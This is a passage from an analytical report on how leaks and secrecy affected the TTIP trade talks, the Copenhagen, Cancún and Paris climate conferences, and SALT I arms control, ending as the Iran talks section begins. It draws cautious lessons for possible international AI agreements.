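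The new policy met only part of the demand for openness. Gheyle and De Ville studied 49 submissions on openness in TTIP sent to the European Ombudsman, the EU's complaints watchdog, in 2014. The 16 business associations were mostly content and asked for clearer explanations of what was already public. One of them, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, could hardly imagine more openness that would not damage the talks. Of the 33 NGOs and trade unions, 25 wanted the EU's own textual proposals and 18 wanted the consolidated texts, which combined both sides' wording. Malmström could grant only the first request, because the consolidated texts also contained the Americans' wording. Those texts stayed confidential.

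### More bargaining power, less room to use it

*Contested EU trade governance* (Heldt, 2019) examines how this partial openness affected the talks, using official documents and interviews with EU officials in Brussels in January 2016. Heldt reports that protest grew, that the EU gained bargaining leverage while the Commission lost freedom to make deals, and that negotiators moved some business to phone calls and unrecorded meetings, as EU ministers had done over lunch.

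A smaller win-set, Putnam's term for the deals that the home side would accept, can give negotiators more leverage but less freedom. If a published proposal rouses consumer groups, and the European Parliament then refuses any weakening of food standards, the Americans must accept those standards or go without a deal, and the Commission can no longer offer concessions on them.

Commission officials told Heldt that openness had helped them in two ways. When the US ignored an EU demand, for instance on sustainable development, the Commission could show its proposal to sympathetic American groups, who would then lobby their own government. The Americans could also see that the EU's positions were genuine and which issues were sensitive for it. Some negotiators worried that too much openness would reveal the EU's minimum terms, but the Commission avoided this by publishing only its opening texts.

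Yet by Heldt's own account, the US Trade Representative made no greater concessions as a result. So the evidence for added leverage is mainly the opinion of officials who carried out the policy. The Americans were also less eager for a deal because their priority was the Pacific agreement, so a tougher position in Brussels may not have worried them much.

The loss of freedom is easier to document. Sigmar Gabriel, the German economy minister, publicly complained about the Commission's offers during the negotiations. To win over German Social Democrats in the European Parliament, the Commission replaced private arbitration with a court of publicly appointed judges in its proposal on investor lawsuits. Heldt suggests that Gabriel's interventions may have been the kind of posturing that the closed-door argument predicts, although he was not at the negotiating table.

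Heldt attributes the protests to the texts the Commission held back. Publishing some texts reminded people that others existed, which made the talks seem more secretive than before. In March 2015, two months after the first large release, 375 organisations signed an open letter demanding all of the texts. That autumn about 200,000 people demonstrated against TTIP in Berlin. One Commission official told Heldt that the EU had published 97 per cent of its negotiating texts. Hardly anyone seems to have used the reading rooms.

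The timing of the protests weakens this account. More than 80 organisations attacked the secrecy of the talks soon after they began, and a coalition of 48 launched a petition to stop the talks in July 2014, months before Malmström's reforms. Openness was at least as much a result of the protests as a cause of them, and the protests might have grown just as fast if the Commission had published nothing. Many protesters also objected to the deal itself, especially the investor lawsuits and the possible effect on food standards. Heldt argues that only full openness, with both sides publishing everything, could have calmed the public, but nobody tested this because it needed American consent.

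Openness on one side also made public criticism lopsided. Verfassungsblog's *Time to Overcome TTIP's Many Informational Asymmetries* points out that researchers studied and criticised the European positions, which they could read, while the American ones remained largely unknown. This suggests that if one government published its proposals for an AI agreement and its partner did not, the open government would probably receive most of the public criticism. It might accept that in exchange for outside advice.

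### The Greenpeace release and the French refusal

On 2 May 2016 Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of TTIP negotiating texts. Alemanno, who teaches EU law, considers it the first leak to show the American position, which it revealed for 13 of the planned 24 chapters. Some of the drafts were about a year old. Greenpeace did not post the original files, because such documents can contain deliberate typing errors or odd formatting that identify whose copy was leaked.

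The Commission replied the same day. Its chief negotiator, Ignacio García Bercero, told journalists that the EU's positions in the texts were already well known, though the American ones might not be (Statewatch, 2016). Malmström wrote that the documents showed what each side was asking for, not an agreement.

On 3 May President François Hollande told a meeting of left-wing politicians in Paris that France would never accept a threat to its farming and culture in exchange for better access to American markets. The Jakarta Post's *France threatens no to US EU trade zone amid new tensions* (2016) quotes his conclusion: "at this stage, France says no". Greenpeace (2016) welcomed the speech and said that even politicians who had broadly favoured an agreement were having second thoughts. The talks continued through the summer, and the Commission published more proposals on 14 July. The talks stalled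 in September, when several member states turned against them. After the American election in November, Malmström said that TTIP was in the freezer.

### Did the leak end the talks?

The sequence makes the leak look decisive, but most of the evidence suggests that it was a minor cause.

Hollande's government probably learned very little from the leak. Member states received detailed reports on every negotiating round through a committee that met weekly, as Novotná explains, so Paris already had a good idea of what the Americans wanted. The leak on 2 May let French voters read about it too. Euronews (2016) described Hollande as deeply unpopular and looking for left-wing support a year before a presidential election. French opposition also predated the leak, and Agence Europe's *France issues another warning against TTIP* (2016) treated the speech as the latest in a series. Greenpeace may have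 determined which day Hollande spoke and how much attention the speech received, but he had reasons to give it anyway.

The negotiators also disagreed on substance. In four rounds in 2016 they made progress on easier matters such as tariffs, but little or none on public procurement or protected regional food names. Hollande's demands in his speech included access to American public contracts. A leak can't explain a deadlock that already existed, although it may have made it harder for the Europeans to offer concessions on those points.

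Novotná puts much of the blame on national leaders. They had asked for the talks and unanimously approved the mandate, but then left the unpopular work of defending the talks to the Commission. Werner Faymann, the Austrian chancellor, agreed to a mandate that included investor lawsuits and later threatened to go to court if the treaty contained them. In 2015 the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, asked governments to stop saying one thing in Brussels and another at home. Under this explanation, the Greenpeace texts gave a pretext to leaders who were already looking for a way out, and they would have found another one without the leak.

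The effects of two larger events are harder to judge. Britain's vote in June 2016 to leave the EU made it unclear how large a market the Americans would get. Donald Trump's election helps to explain why nobody revived the talks, though it can't have caused the standstill, which began two months earlier. Trump had not mentioned TTIP in the campaign, and his administration dropped the Pacific agreement on its first working day but sent mixed signals about TTIP.

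Other leaked agreements survived, including the Canadian one, though the Belgian region of Wallonia nearly stopped it in October 2016. In June 2017 Greenpeace Netherlands published texts from the EU's talks with Japan, and that agreement took effect in 2019. A month before that leak, Novotná had noted that the Japanese talks aroused almost no public reaction. When the TTIP texts leaked, people had already been marching against the agreement for months. Three cases prove little, but they fit the idea that a leak does most damage where opponents have already organised.

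On the day of Hollande's speech, Alemanno called the leak's impact "embarrassingly modest". The texts contained no proof that the EU was about to give in to American demands, so Alemanno thought they strengthened its negotiating position. The Verfassungsblog post, a shorter version of the same article, is more pessimistic. By then several EU leaders wanted to re-examine the Commission's mandate, and more national parliaments were asking for a vote. The leak probably hastened the end of negotiations that would have failed anyway. The talks had made little progress by the time of the leak, so TTIP does not prove that leaks kill treaties.

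### The trade lobby's complaint and the case for open texts

Business groups thought the leakers had behaved unfairly. After a TTIP leak, the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), an American trade lobby, complained that opponents find a document, exaggerate its importance and attack it, knowing that officials cannot answer fully without breaking their own confidentiality rules. It said negotiators then lose time, which leaves room for further attacks. The NFTC added that leaked positions rarely surprise anyone, and that governments overstate them on purpose so they can retreat later.

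The last point weakens the complaint, because publishing positions does little harm if everyone already knows and discounts them. The point about officials who cannot answer is stronger, and the events of May 2016 support it. García Bercero could dismiss the European half of the leak because the Commission had already published its side. The American government could not give that answer. A government that expects its AI negotiations to leak could copy the Commission and publish its own opening proposals, which would not require its partner's consent.

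IP-Watch's *Don't Keep the Trans-Pacific Partnership Talks Secret* (2015) argues that trade agreements affecting free speech, privacy and public health should not be kept as secret as a tariff schedule. It objects that the US Trade Representative classifies even documents that American officials wrote as "foreign government information". The Verfassungsblog post adds that secrecy makes leaks more political and so undermines the trust it is supposed to protect.

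WikiLeaks published drafts of a separate agreement on trade in services, and one analysis of them seemed to imply that foreign marijuana sellers would be free to flood Vancouver. A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations thought this absurd, but still considered the leak a public service and wanted governments to negotiate such texts under full public scrutiny. Open texts would not prevent bad readings, but officials would be free to correct them.

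After TTIP collapsed, the Commission decided to publish all of its negotiating texts in future trade talks, but leaks continued. Greenpeace Netherlands lists releases from the EU's negotiations with the South American bloc Mercosur in December 2017 and October 2020.

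## Climate talks: the leaked Copenhagen draft, and the effect of length and complexity

The best-known leak in climate diplomacy showed most of the world's governments that a few others had been drafting the outcome without them, whereas both sides in the leaked trade talks had known they were negotiating with each other. The climate leak happened in Copenhagen in December 2009, at a conference meant to settle what would follow the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emission limits for rich countries. More than 190 governments took part and in practice decided by consensus.

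### How the Danish hosts wrote their draft

Denmark presided over the conference, and two parts of its government disagreed about how to run it. *The Runaway Summit*, by Meilstrup (2010), draws on interviews with the ministers and officials involved. The climate minister, Connie Hedegaard, wanted to work through the UN's formal negotiating groups, but the prime minister's office had little faith in them. In the summer of 2009 that office began writing its own compromise text for heads of government to settle. The UN climate secretariat and the climate ministry's experts warned against this, because the president of such a conference normally helps the parties negotiate and does not put forward proposals.

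Over the autumn the Danes tested the text in private meetings, mostly with EU countries, the United States, Canada and Australia. They also consulted Brazil, China, India, Mexico and the Maldives, among others. Shortly before the conference they invited 20 to 30 countries to discuss the text together. The United States, Russia and China refused to come unless they received it beforehand. The government had decided, at Hedegaard's insistence, not to circulate copies, but the prime minister's office sent them anyway.

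According to WWF-Canada's *Inside the Copenhagen negotiations*, copies of the draft began leaking over the weekend, and the British newspaper The Guardian published one on 8 December, the second day of the conference. Meilstrup attributes the leak to developing countries but doesn't name any.

### What it contained and who objected

The leaked text, dated 27 November, was a "political agreement" that left a legally binding one for later. It aimed to keep warming below 2°C. Down To Earth's *The Danish proposal surfaces* reported that global emissions would peak by 2020. World Nuclear News' *First days of Copenhagen talks* reported that they would halve by 2050, with developed countries cutting theirs by 80 per cent. Developing countries would together keep their emissions below the expected path by a percentage that the Danes had left blank. The text mentioned $10 billion a year from 2012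 to 2015 to help poor countries adapt.

The Guardian's *Copenhagen climate summit in disarray after 'Danish text' leak* reported that the draft would limit people in poor countries to 1.44 tonnes of carbon each by 2050, while allowing people in rich countries 2.67 tonnes. These figures became a symbol of the draft's unfairness, but they came from a confidential analysis by developing countries, which probably derived them from the draft's overall targets.

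Lumumba Di-Aping, the Sudanese diplomat who chaired the Group of 77 and China, objected to both the procedure and the content. *Leaked Danish text dominates corridor talk at Copenhagen* (Raman, 2009) reports that he considered the content the more serious problem, because the draft would replace the Kyoto Protocol and give developing countries new obligations. Raman works for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of those countries. According to Capital FM (2009), Di-Aping also said the group would not walk out, because failure would do it too much harm, but would not sign an unfair deal.

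The leak seems to have been both defensive and offensive, because the draft's opponents wanted to avoid new commitments themselves and hold rich countries to stronger ones. A leaked AI agreement could divide countries in the same way. Countries without frontier developers might object to rules that bind their own firms while demanding stricter ones for countries that have such developers.

### How the conference ended

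The formal groups made little progress in the first week. On 16 December Hedegaard handed the presidency to the prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, and said Denmark would table two new texts based on the parties' own. Brazil, China, India and others objected at once. China's delegate said the hosts could not "put forward text from the sky". According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), the dispute took up an entire day of negotiations, and the parties agreed to use only the texts their working groups had written.

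On the last day, leaders from about 28 countries themselves drafted a three-page compromise, the Copenhagen Accord. Barack Obama settled the remaining points with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa and announced an agreement before the other governments had seen it. Many delegates learned of it on the internet. Rasmussen gave delegates an hour to read it during a session that began at three in the morning. Venezuela, Bolivia, Cuba and Nicaragua led the objections to the process, and the conference only "took note" of the accord.

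The Accord kept the 2°C goal and promised poorer countries $30 billion over three years, rising to $100 billion a year by 2020. But it let each country choose its own emission target and, unlike the leaked draft, set no global target for 2050. China had resisted numerical targets in the final talks, including one for rich countries' own cuts.

### Separating the leak from the exclusion

Yvo de Boer, who headed the UN climate secretariat, wrote to his staff afterwards that the Danish text had "destroyed two years of effort in one fell swoop". In the letter, which Meilstrup quotes, de Boer blamed the presentation of the text at an informal meeting a week before the conference, when the text had not yet appeared in the press.

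Some of the outrage was probably tactical. De Boer told reporters that Di-Aping had attended that informal meeting, according to International Business Times. NRDC, an American environmental group, pointed out in *Danish Text…What Is All the Fuss from Copenhagen* that key developing countries had already seen the text, and argued that small groups always prepare high-stakes summits. But most governments had not been at the meeting. Raman describes delegates asking campaigners for copies, and one delegate who had seen the text but could not keep it.

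The events of 16 December suggest that the exclusion would have caused a fight even without the leak. Denmark had not yet presented its new texts, and delegates objected to a host writing texts at all. This evidence is limited, because the leak had already made delegates suspicious of anything Danish. Still, the hosts had always planned to present their compromise, and the countries left out of the drafting would have learned of it then.

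The leak did add some harm of its own. The published document was an older version of half of the proposal. The other half covered the Kyoto Protocol, so readers concluded that Denmark meant to abandon the protocol. That fear had some basis, since the Danes had spent much of the autumn working on a single agreement to replace both negotiating tracks. The government also responded badly. Down To Earth reported that, on the day The Guardian put a copy online, the government issued a press release denying that the proposal existed. Because the leak came on the second day of the conference, delegates had ten days left in which they could distrust the presidency.

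The leak probably did not prevent a binding treaty. Rasmussen had said in October that one was no longer possible in Copenhagen. The United States would not go beyond a 17 per cent cut from 2005 levels, and China rejected international checks on its emissions. The leak may have helped to deny the Accord formal adoption, but this is uncertain, because Earth Negotiations Bulletin found that the vast majority of countries considered the final process representative enough and supported adoption, and under the consensus rule a handful could still block it. Most of the damage to trust between negotiators seems to have come from the exclusion of other countries. The leak determined when that exclusion became public and how bad it looked.

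Private meetings in themselves had not caused this trouble. From 2005 to 2009 Hedegaard hosted six rounds of the Greenland Dialogue, where 20 to 30 ministers from rich and poor countries talked informally, on the understanding that nobody would quote them by name. Ministers liked the meetings, which Meilstrup credits with bringing Hedegaard much closer to China's chief negotiator. Their purpose was to exchange views, not to produce a text that other countries would have to accept.

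### Cancún and Paris: closed rooms without a hidden text

Mexico hosted the next conference, in Cancún in 2010, and tried to run it differently. In *The management of multilateral negotiations*, Monheim (2015) compares the two conferences using 55 confidential interviews with senior negotiators, UN officials, organisers and observers. All the interviewees said the Copenhagen process had not been transparent, and 97 per cent called it exclusive. For Cancún, 76 per cent called the process transparent and 87 per cent called it inclusive. The countries' power and interests had hardly changed in a year, so Monheim attributes much of the difference in results to how the hosts managed the talks.

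The Mexican president of the conference, Patricia Espinosa, promised delegates "no hidden text and no secret negotiations". *COP President announces Ministerial inputs, assures transparent process* (Chee, 2010) reports that she asked pairs of ministers, usually one from a developed and one from a developing country, to consult on the hardest topics. They were to approach any delegation they thought relevant, remain open to all, and let others draft compromise wording. Egypt, speaking for the Arab countries, was still uneasy and said that Copenhagen had begun a little like this. Small informal meetings continued, but Monheim reports that any country could join them.

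Yet Cancún ended with a text from the presidency. On the final day Espinosa issued two documents with no disputed wording left, and delegates had about three hours to read them. Raman, in *Cancun texts adopted, overriding Bolivia's objections*, says that Mexico offered them as a package that countries could only accept or reject as a whole. Bolivia objected that nobody had authorised anyone to write them. Espinosa ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto, and declared the documents adopted, to general applause. This is hard to reconcile with Monheim's statement that the Mexicans refrained from drafting a compromise text. They did, however, avoid circulating a rival text among selected countries beforehand, and the cover notes stated that the parties themselves had asked the president for a complete text.

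Monheim's percentages also call for some caution. Quotations in the paper date from 2011, after the outcomes of both conferences were known, and people tend to remember the process behind a good result more kindly. Cancún also had advantages unrelated to its hosts, since negotiators could reuse the compromises in the Accord and many feared that a second failure would end the UN talks. Monheim acknowledges both points. The comparison is therefore good evidence that management matters, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

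France took a similar approach at the 2015 climate conference in Paris. The French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, opened the talks by promising that the presidency had no hidden agenda or secret plan. Tubiana, the French climate ambassador, has written that the presidency stressed an inclusive process to rebuild the trust lost in Copenhagen.

Much of the bargaining was still closed. The French used a format called the indaba, named after Zulu and Xhosa community meetings, which diplomats first tried at the 2011 climate talks in Durban. In Durban, negotiators from the main countries stood in a circle in the middle of the hall and talked within earshot of observers. In Paris, the French held indabas behind closed doors, according to a news live blog preserved by News Sniffer, and the meetings reportedly shortened the draft quickly. *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (Dimitrov, 2016)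 also describes closed-door battles over the most contentious issues. With little more than a day left, the Third World Network reported that all parties were praising the transparency of the process, though some worried that this transparency would not last as the deadline approached.

*Paris Agreement on Climate Change: Made in USA* points out that the Paris Agreement had the same core features as the Copenhagen Accord, which some governments had rejected in 2009. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement six years later, and the article lists good management as one of many reasons for the different outcome. Still, Paris shows that governments will accept closed meetings if they know the meetings are taking place and trust the host not to produce a text written elsewhere. The organisers of AI talks could plausibly hold closed meetings on the same terms, though this is an inference from climate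 diplomacy.

### Why some negotiations last longer

The climate talks had taken two years to reach Copenhagen and took another six to reach Paris. Simonelli (2011) studied how long multilateral agreements take to negotiate. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose (2012) examined 88 regional trade agreements and found that talks took longer when more countries took part and when those countries came from different regions. If the same is true for AI, a treaty open to every region would probably be slow to negotiate.

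These studies are about the duration of negotiations, not leaks, and nobody seems to have tested whether longer negotiations leak more. Testing this would be hard because a controversial subject can make talks both slow and leaky, so the two could go together without one causing the other. Leaks can also lengthen talks, because negotiators spend time repairing the damage. Without data, a simple calculation still gives a reason to expect longer talks to leak more.

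### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose that each person with access to a draft leaks it with probability p in any given month, independently of everyone else. The chance that one person keeps quiet for one month is 1 − p. For nobody to leak, every person has to keep quiet in every month, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^(people × months).

Take p as 0.1 per cent, or one in a thousand:

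| People with access | Months | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3% |
| 10 | 24 | 21% |
| 100 | 3 | 26% |
| 100 | 24 | 91% |

The risk of a leak depends only on the number of people multiplied by the number of months. Ten people over 24 months is 240 person-months and 100 people over three months is 300, so the two carry similar risks. With this p, a leak becomes more likely than not at about 690 person-months, or 29 people for two years.

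The value of p is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If p were a tenth as large, the chance in the last row would fall from 91 to 21 per cent. Castle and Pelc's finding that trade leaks cluster around new provisions suggests that p would be fairly high in AI talks, but does not give a value for it.

The assumption of independence is also wrong, because people leak for shared reasons. A clause that alarms one official will alarm colleagues in the same ministry, so the risk is high in some negotiations and close to zero in others. Suppose that nobody would ever leak in half of all negotiations, and that p is 0.2 per cent in the other half. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of a leak with 100 people over 24 months falls from 91 per cent to about 50. Fewer negotiations leak, but those that do tend to leak repeatedly. Copenhagen fits this pattern. Earth Negotiations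 Bulletin notes that other groups, expecting a Danish text, wrote their own drafts, some of which also leaked. Versions of the Accord leaked on the last night as well.

The formula also leaves out how much harm a leak does. Leaking a first draft that nobody expects to survive may do less harm than leaking a nearly final one, and a leak in the last week leaves both opponents and negotiators little time to respond.

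### Complexity: more trades, more people

Adding topics to a negotiation can make agreement possible. Suppose country A wants country B's companies to report dangerous incidents with their AI models, which would benefit A by 5 points and harm B by 3. B wants access to A's advanced chips, which would benefit B by 5 points and harm A by 3. Each country would refuse the other's request on its own, but if they agree to both, each comes out 2 points ahead. The Copenhagen Accord combined topics in this way, with money for poorer countries alongside some international review of what developing countries did about their emissions.

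But each topic brings in its own people. Incident reports concern AI regulators, while chips concern export-control officials and the manufacturers who lobby them. In the example, if each topic needs ten people and the talks last a year, adding a second topic raises the chance of a leak from 11 to 21 per cent. The risk grows further if the second topic also makes the talks longer.

Package deals are also vulnerable to partial leaks. Negotiators often follow the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, which lets them offer a concession on one topic while they wait for a gain on another. If only the chapter on incident reports leaks, B's companies see what they would lose but not the chips B would get in return. Readers of the leaked half of the Danish proposal similarly saw new duties for developing countries but not the part that dealt with Kyoto.

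Organisers can limit this by giving people only the chapters they work on. In its last days the Copenhagen conference split one of its two negotiating tracks into nine drafting groups, on topics from forests to finance. If 100 negotiators work in ten separate groups, the chance that something leaks in two years is still 91 per cent under the same assumptions, but each leak exposes only a tenth of the agreement. But few people can then see which trades are possible across groups, and a small country may not have enough staff to follow every group.

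Complexity also helps to explain why the Danes wrote their text. During 2009, one working group's text grew to nearly 200 pages, with thousands of brackets marking disputed wording. One delegate who regretted the rejection of the Danish plan told Earth Negotiations Bulletin that heads of state could not negotiate from such documents. Somebody had to write a short version, and any small group that did so would leave most countries out.

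AI negotiators could face the same problem if they attempt a broad treaty. Talks on a narrow agreement between a few governments, such as one to warn each other about serious incidents, might need a dozen people for a few months and could well stay confidential. A treaty among dozens of states on testing, chips, liability and open models would probably take years, and its negotiators should expect drafts to leak. They could reduce the damage by agreeing at the start who may write a compromise text and when every delegation will see it.

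## Arms control: SALT I and the Iran nuclear talks

Arms control is probably the closest precedent for an AI agreement between rival powers. Each side is asked to limit something it considers vital to its security, and neither takes the other's word that it will comply. Arms control also offers clear examples of secret talks. In 1971 two men settled the outline of the first agreement to limit American and Soviet strategic weapons without telling the official negotiators. In 2013 American and Iranian diplomats met secretly in Oman while the United States and five other powers were openly negotiating with Iran.

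### A second channel for SALT

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and alternated between that city and Vienna. Gerard Smith, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American delegation, and Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet one. At their first meeting they agreed to keep the sessions classified and to hold no press briefings, according to Tal's *SALT Begins*.

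By the end of 1970 the talks were stuck. The Soviet Union was quickly adding long-range missiles, while the United States had the more ambitious programme of anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot other missiles down. Moscow wanted a treaty on ABMs alone. President Nixon wanted limits on offensive missiles in the same package, because the American ABM programme was his main bargaining chip. According to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, the outline of the dispute had reached the press through leaks and informed guesswork, despite the confidentiality rule.

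Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, already had a private channel to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger used it to propose a trade in which the two countries would conclude an ABM agreement and stop building new land-based long-range missiles until they had a formal agreement on offensive weapons. Their leaders would set out this framework in an exchange of letters, and the official delegations would then work out the details. Within about a month Dobrynin reported that the Soviet leadership accepted the idea in principle, but settling the wording took until May.

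*Back Channel Negotiation* (Wanis-St. John, 2016) lists three reasons Kissinger gave for moving negotiations into the White House, all of them problems inside Washington: pressure from Congress, officials who strayed from White House policy, and diplomats who leaked. Garrity and Mahan, who worked from Nixon's secret tapes, add another reason: Nixon wanted personal credit for an agreement and feared that Smith and the secretary of state, William Rogers, would get it instead.

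So the White House hid the channel mainly from its own government. Rogers, Smith and the secretary of defence did not know it existed. On 26 February Nixon held a meeting with Rogers for the record, in which he mentioned "writing a letter or something", and he later cited this as proof that he had consulted Rogers.

### The negotiator who did not know

In May 1971 the two channels came into conflict. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reproduces an 11 May telephone call in which Kissinger and Dobrynin tried to work out what had gone wrong.

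At a dinner on 4 May, Semenov hinted to Smith that Moscow might combine an ABM agreement with restraint on offensive missiles. The following Sunday he elaborated for five hours on a boat trip. Smith took this for a new Soviet offer, but it closely resembled what Kissinger had proposed to Dobrynin four months earlier. Smith reported it to Washington and wanted to return to Vienna with an answer. Kissinger could not tell Smith to ignore the offer because, as he complained to Dobrynin, "no one knows I have talked with you". But if Smith replied formally, the United States would be negotiating the same deal in two places through people with different information.

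Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to offer anything and that the Soviet delegation knew nothing of the private talks. Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith* reports instead that the Kremlin kept Semenov informed and that he sought a better deal from Smith. Dobrynin's remarks were inconsistent, since he also said that Moscow had told Semenov not to talk. If Semenov did know, the Soviet side could compare two sets of American terms while the chief American negotiator knew only one.

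An AI negotiation could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a president's adviser privately offers a rival government a 45-day testing period while the official delegation, unaware of the offer, is still asking for 60 days. If the rival's diplomats know both figures, they have no reason to discuss 60 days seriously.

### One vague sentence and a year of argument

On 20 May Nixon and the Soviet government announced that they would concentrate that year on limiting ABMs and, together with an ABM agreement, would agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. Kissinger's *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* counts this agreed approach among the channel's significant results.

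Kissinger wanted the word "simultaneously" in the Soviet letter so that Moscow could not take the ABM treaty and then stall on missiles. Dobrynin replied that the letter already implied this, and that going back to his superiors would cause more delay. Kissinger settled for recording the American interpretation in his own memorandum.

Smith first saw the draft announcement over breakfast with Kissinger on 19 May, a day before its release. As a specialist, he quickly found weak points. According to his record of the meeting, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said that the drafting was imprecise and that critics would attack a text in which two countries merely agreed to agree. He also said that the text weakened the American bargaining position by assuming there would be an ABM agreement. In his memoirs, Smith recalled also pointing out that the freeze seemed to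 leave out submarine missiles. Kissinger said he would try to make one correction but had no room for others.

The delegations reconvened in Helsinki on 8 July and found that they disagreed about what their governments had decided. The Americans thought that "together with" meant negotiating both agreements in parallel, while the Soviets wanted to finish the ABM treaty first. They also disagreed about when the freeze would start and whether it covered submarine missiles. Garrity and Mahan write that nearly a year passed between the announced breakthrough and the signing, and that Kissinger and Dobrynin had to intervene again during that time. In April 1972 Kissinger travelled secretly to Moscow to rescue the talks.

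Secrecy was only partly to blame. Kissinger knew that the crucial word was missing and went ahead anyway, and a more precise text might have produced no announcement in May. The official negotiators also made mistakes. In an interview about fifteen years later, Smith told WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, that his own side had offered the Soviets the option of defending only the two capitals. The Soviets accepted, but the Americans then decided they didn't want it and took months to back out.

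Critics have also blamed the closed process for the failure to restrict MIRVs, which let a single missile carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. This charge is weaker, because Nixon and Kissinger had already rejected a ban, and letting Smith into the back channel would not have changed what the president wanted. Nixon eventually let the delegation propose a limit through the official channel, but Smith recalled the proposal as "hedged about with impossible conditions".

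Kissinger argued in his defence that only a highly secretive process could have produced the result, according to a note Smith made on 19 May. Smith told Kissinger that he cared more about the product than the process and thought the product was good. Rogers was much angrier. He told Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, that he did not need to be involved but did have to be informed.

Nixon rejected the compromise of showing the text to one trusted specialist a month earlier because he did not trust Smith. Smith told WGBH that even the delegation's ordinary instructions tended to arrive late, because the president disliked hearing about errors in them.

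### The leak of July 1971

On 23 July 1971, two weeks into the Helsinki round, William Beecher of *The New York Times* published an article on the American position. Osborn (1973), the CIA's director of security, called it "devastatingly accurate" in *Press Allegations re Use of Agency Polygraph*. The article quoted a presidential memorandum that the White House had sent to Smith a few days earlier. Osborn referred only to "American proposals", though accounts of the affair often say that the article revealed the American fallback position, the terms Washington would accept if its first offer failed.

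Nixon telephoned his adviser John Ehrlichman early the next morning and demanded lie-detector tests that weekend for everyone who had had access to the memorandum. They were to give up their tennis games and trips to Bermuda, according to Haldeman (1971), in *H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection*. In the Oval Office that day, his aides said this meant testing 20 or 30 people, and Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, warned that 10 to 15 of them would resign. In the transcript, the Nixon Library's *Conversation No. 545-3*, Nixon says the leak could jeopardise the American negotiating position. He wanted a new classification for the most important papers, with numbered copies, and a signed promise from everyone who received them to take a lie-detector test. He also wanted several hundred officials each at the State and Defense Departments to sign such promises at once. TIME's *More Evidence* later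 quoted him as saying he didn't know how accurate the machines were but knew "they'll scare the hell out of people".

Haldeman's entry for the same day records that Nixon was also pressing for more leaks to the *Chicago Tribune*. These would have been plants, in Pozen's sense, whereas the leaks Nixon objected to were ones he had not chosen.

His aides persuaded him to settle for a short list. The prime suspect was a Defense Department official who had reportedly spent two hours with Beecher that week and whose views resembled those in the article. Osborn records that this man and three officials from Smith's agency took the test within days, and that it cleared all four. We therefore can't tell whether the leak was defensive or offensive.

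The search did more damage to the White House than to the leaker. Its organisers, Egil Krogh and David Young, ran the unit that became known as the Plumbers. That September its operatives broke into the office of a psychiatrist who had treated Daniel Ellsberg, the source of the Pentagon Papers. The burglary became part of the scandal that forced Nixon to resign.

### Why the treaty was signed all the same

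Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty and an interim freeze on offensive missiles in Moscow on 26 May 1972, ten months after Beecher's article.

The Soviet Union seems to have stayed in the talks after the leak mainly because it wanted the agreement. Smith pointed out to WGBH that the talks had continued even though American aircraft bombed the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong a month before the signing and hit a Soviet ship. If the Soviet government was prepared to overlook that, it was unlikely to walk out over a newspaper article.

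Moscow probably also learned less from the leak than Nixon feared. Smith noted that budget hearings and trade magazines already described American weapons in great detail. The central trade had been public since 20 May, so Moscow could still learn only how far Washington would compromise on the details.

Each side could also check compliance with the treaty by counting the other's missile silos from satellites, and Smith said he would have had nothing to do with an agreement that relied on trust. The negotiators therefore needed little of the trust that a leak damages. An AI agreement with weaker verification would have to rely more on trust, so a similar leak might do it more harm. If this inference is right, better verification would also make negotiations less vulnerable to leaks.

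The leak may still have done harm. A side that has read the other's fallback position can wait for it to be offered, so the leak may have affected the terms of the treaty even if it did not affect whether there was one. The long delay is harder to attribute to the leak, because the quarrel over what the May announcement meant was already apparent on 8 July, before the article appeared.

A State Department history held by the Reagan Library describes the Moscow summit as "Substantial Achievement Marred by Considerable Confusion". The Senate approved the ABM Treaty 88 to 2, and it stayed in force for thirty years.

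### Whom leaders hide talks from

One famous case can't show whether secret talks usually succeed. *The Sound of Silence*, a dissertation on American negotiations for military bases abroad, covers 218 rounds of talks and 59 agreements between 1939 and 1971, reconstructed largely from archives. It examines when leaders acknowledge or hide such talks, and whether that choice affects what they concede and whether they reach agreement.

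The dissertation argues that leaders hide talks mainly from other countries rather than from their own citizens. A government that lets in American forces, for example, may worry about how a neighbour or a hostile power will react. In the statistical analysis, which controls for domestic politics, a state's relative power shapes both how its leaders handle information and how their choices affect the chance of a deal. There is therefore no general link between secrecy and agreement, since the same choice can have different effects for strong and weak states.

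SALT fits this finding only partly. Kissinger worried about foreign audiences. He removed phrases from Nixon's statement that might have made Europeans suspect that the superpowers were arranging the world between them, and he and Nixon discussed how to reassure China. But they put most of their effort into deceiving people in Washington. Base talks are also a limited guide to talks between enemies, because the host government and the United States usually wanted to cooperate, and every negotiation in the sample involved the United States. For AI, the finding is mainly a reason to ask which third countries a negotiation is being kept secret from, because those countries are the most likely to object when they find out.

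### The Oman channel

Open negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China failed in late 2011. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Secret Negotiations*, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton then asked a relatively junior aide, Jake Sullivan, to open a secret contact with Iranian officials. She chose someone junior because colleagues and reporters were less likely to notice his absence. William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, joined later.

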